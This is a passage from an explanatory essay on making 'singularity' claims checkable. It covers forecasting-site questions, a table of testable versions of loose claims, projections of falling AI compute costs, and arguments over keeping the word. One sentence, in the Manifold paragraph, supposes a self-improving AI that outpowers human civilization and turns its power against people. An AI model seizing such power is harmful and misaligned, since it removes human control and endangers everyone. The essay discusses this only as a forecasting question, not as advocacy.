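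Metaculus made the starting point checkable by defining weak AGI with a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a test of ambiguous sentences. Some readers objected that a system could pass them all and be poor at everything else, in which case the period being measured would begin before anything most people would call AGI existed. A related question leaves intelligence aside and asks for the first year in which world GDP is 25 per cent higher than in every previous year. Comparing against every previous year rules out a recovery from a slump. But growth from any cause would meet the threshold, regardless of who benefited.

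*Manifold*, another forecasting site, hosted a question closer to what people usually mean by the singularity. *How many years until the singularity?* (2022) was to close when a self-improving AI "outpowers the combined might of human civilization". Its writer promised only to try to close it, and if the AI used its power against people, there might be nobody left to do so. A user asked what would happen if the AI were that powerful but passive, and people stayed in control, a case two honest judges could easily decide differently.

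### Three loose sentences made checkable

Each of the following sentences can become several statements, some of which may be true while others are false.

| Loose sentence | Checkable version | What would show it to be false | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are in the singularity | AI has made at least one leading company improve its models 50 per cent faster than before October 2025 | Company data that show a smaller gain, or another cause | Probably true, on METR's tentative estimate |
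| | AI outperforms the best people at practically all intellectual work | Several fields in which experts still do better | False |
| | World output is 25 per cent higher in 2026 than in any previous year | National accounts | False |
| The singularity will end scarcity | Ten years after the first superintelligence, AI work that needed $1 billion of computing in 2026 will need less than $1,000 | The cost of repeating the same work | Open |
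| | Ten years after the first superintelligence, everyone in the world will be able to afford a healthy diet | Surveys of incomes and food prices | Open |
| We already live in post-scarcity | The world's food supply contains more energy than its people need | Food supply figures below average needs | True |
| | Everyone in the world can afford a healthy diet | Surveys of incomes and food prices | False |

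Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. A fourfold yearly fall would cut the cost by a factor of about a million in ten years, from $1 billion to just under $1,000. They warn that the saving may be smaller if much useful work comes to require larger models.

This projection extends existing trends and, according to its source, doesn't depend on further breakthroughs in what the best models can do. The cost could therefore fall that far without any singularity. To credit the singularity, a speaker would have to predict that costs will fall faster after a superintelligence arrives than before. Many people could still be unable to afford the healthy diet in the same year.

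Speakers may object that they meant none of these versions. The objection is useful if they then say what they did mean. But someone who rejects every version that could turn out to be false has not made a claim about the world.

### Should people stop using the word "singularity"?

The best-known proposal to drop the word "singularity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that people have used the word in many different senses and that it has picked up an "almost millenarian" aura of technological utopia. Most of those meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he writes about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead.

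People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, also no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers. They speak of an "intelligence explosion", or of a "hard takeoff" if superintelligence arrives suddenly and a "soft takeoff" if it arrives gradually. With separate terms, people can say that AI might improve itself slowly, or that superintelligence might arrive suddenly without any self-improvement, which is hard if "singularity" means both self-improvement and sudden arrival.

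More keeps the word "singularity", but he also worries that people will treat a singularity with a fixed date as a kind of salvation that others will bring about for them. In 2002 he already knew of people who hoped to live for a very long time but apparently neglected exercise and diet because they expected medicine to cure ageing first.

But narrower terms can mislead too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" that ends in hyperbolic growth, which mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. Anyone who heard only the word "slow" would get the wrong idea. "AGI" sounds more technical than "singularity", but Aguilera Briones found that it could not support a clear verdict either. He examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he compared the claim with five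 families of definitions and found that it held only under the family based on task performance.

More keeps the word "singularity" because he expects a broader change than any of the narrower terms describe. He calls it a "surge", in which people's bodies, minds and lifespans change along with their machines. Growth would stay finite, and different people might go through the change at different times. He still thinks "singularity" fits, because the change would be brief by historical standards and life afterwards would be largely incomprehensible to people today. Common usage is also a practical reason to keep the word. Genewein and colleagues note that people now commonly use it for the outcome of any rapid AI takeoff, even without a mathematical singularity. Specialists who avoid the word will not stop company heads and journalists from using it, and may find it harder to answer them.

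Aguilera Briones sensibly suggests asking what a term is for. People who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness, but those who must decide whether something has happened, because a contract or regulation depends on it, need a precise term. "Singularity" therefore works well enough as the name of a subject, as in the title of a book or conference, but the claim that "the singularity has arrived" needs a narrower term or a stated threshold. Similarly, "post-scarcity" is a convenient name for the question of how people would live if they had enough, but a government that wants to know whether its citizens have enough to eat should measure food insecurity.
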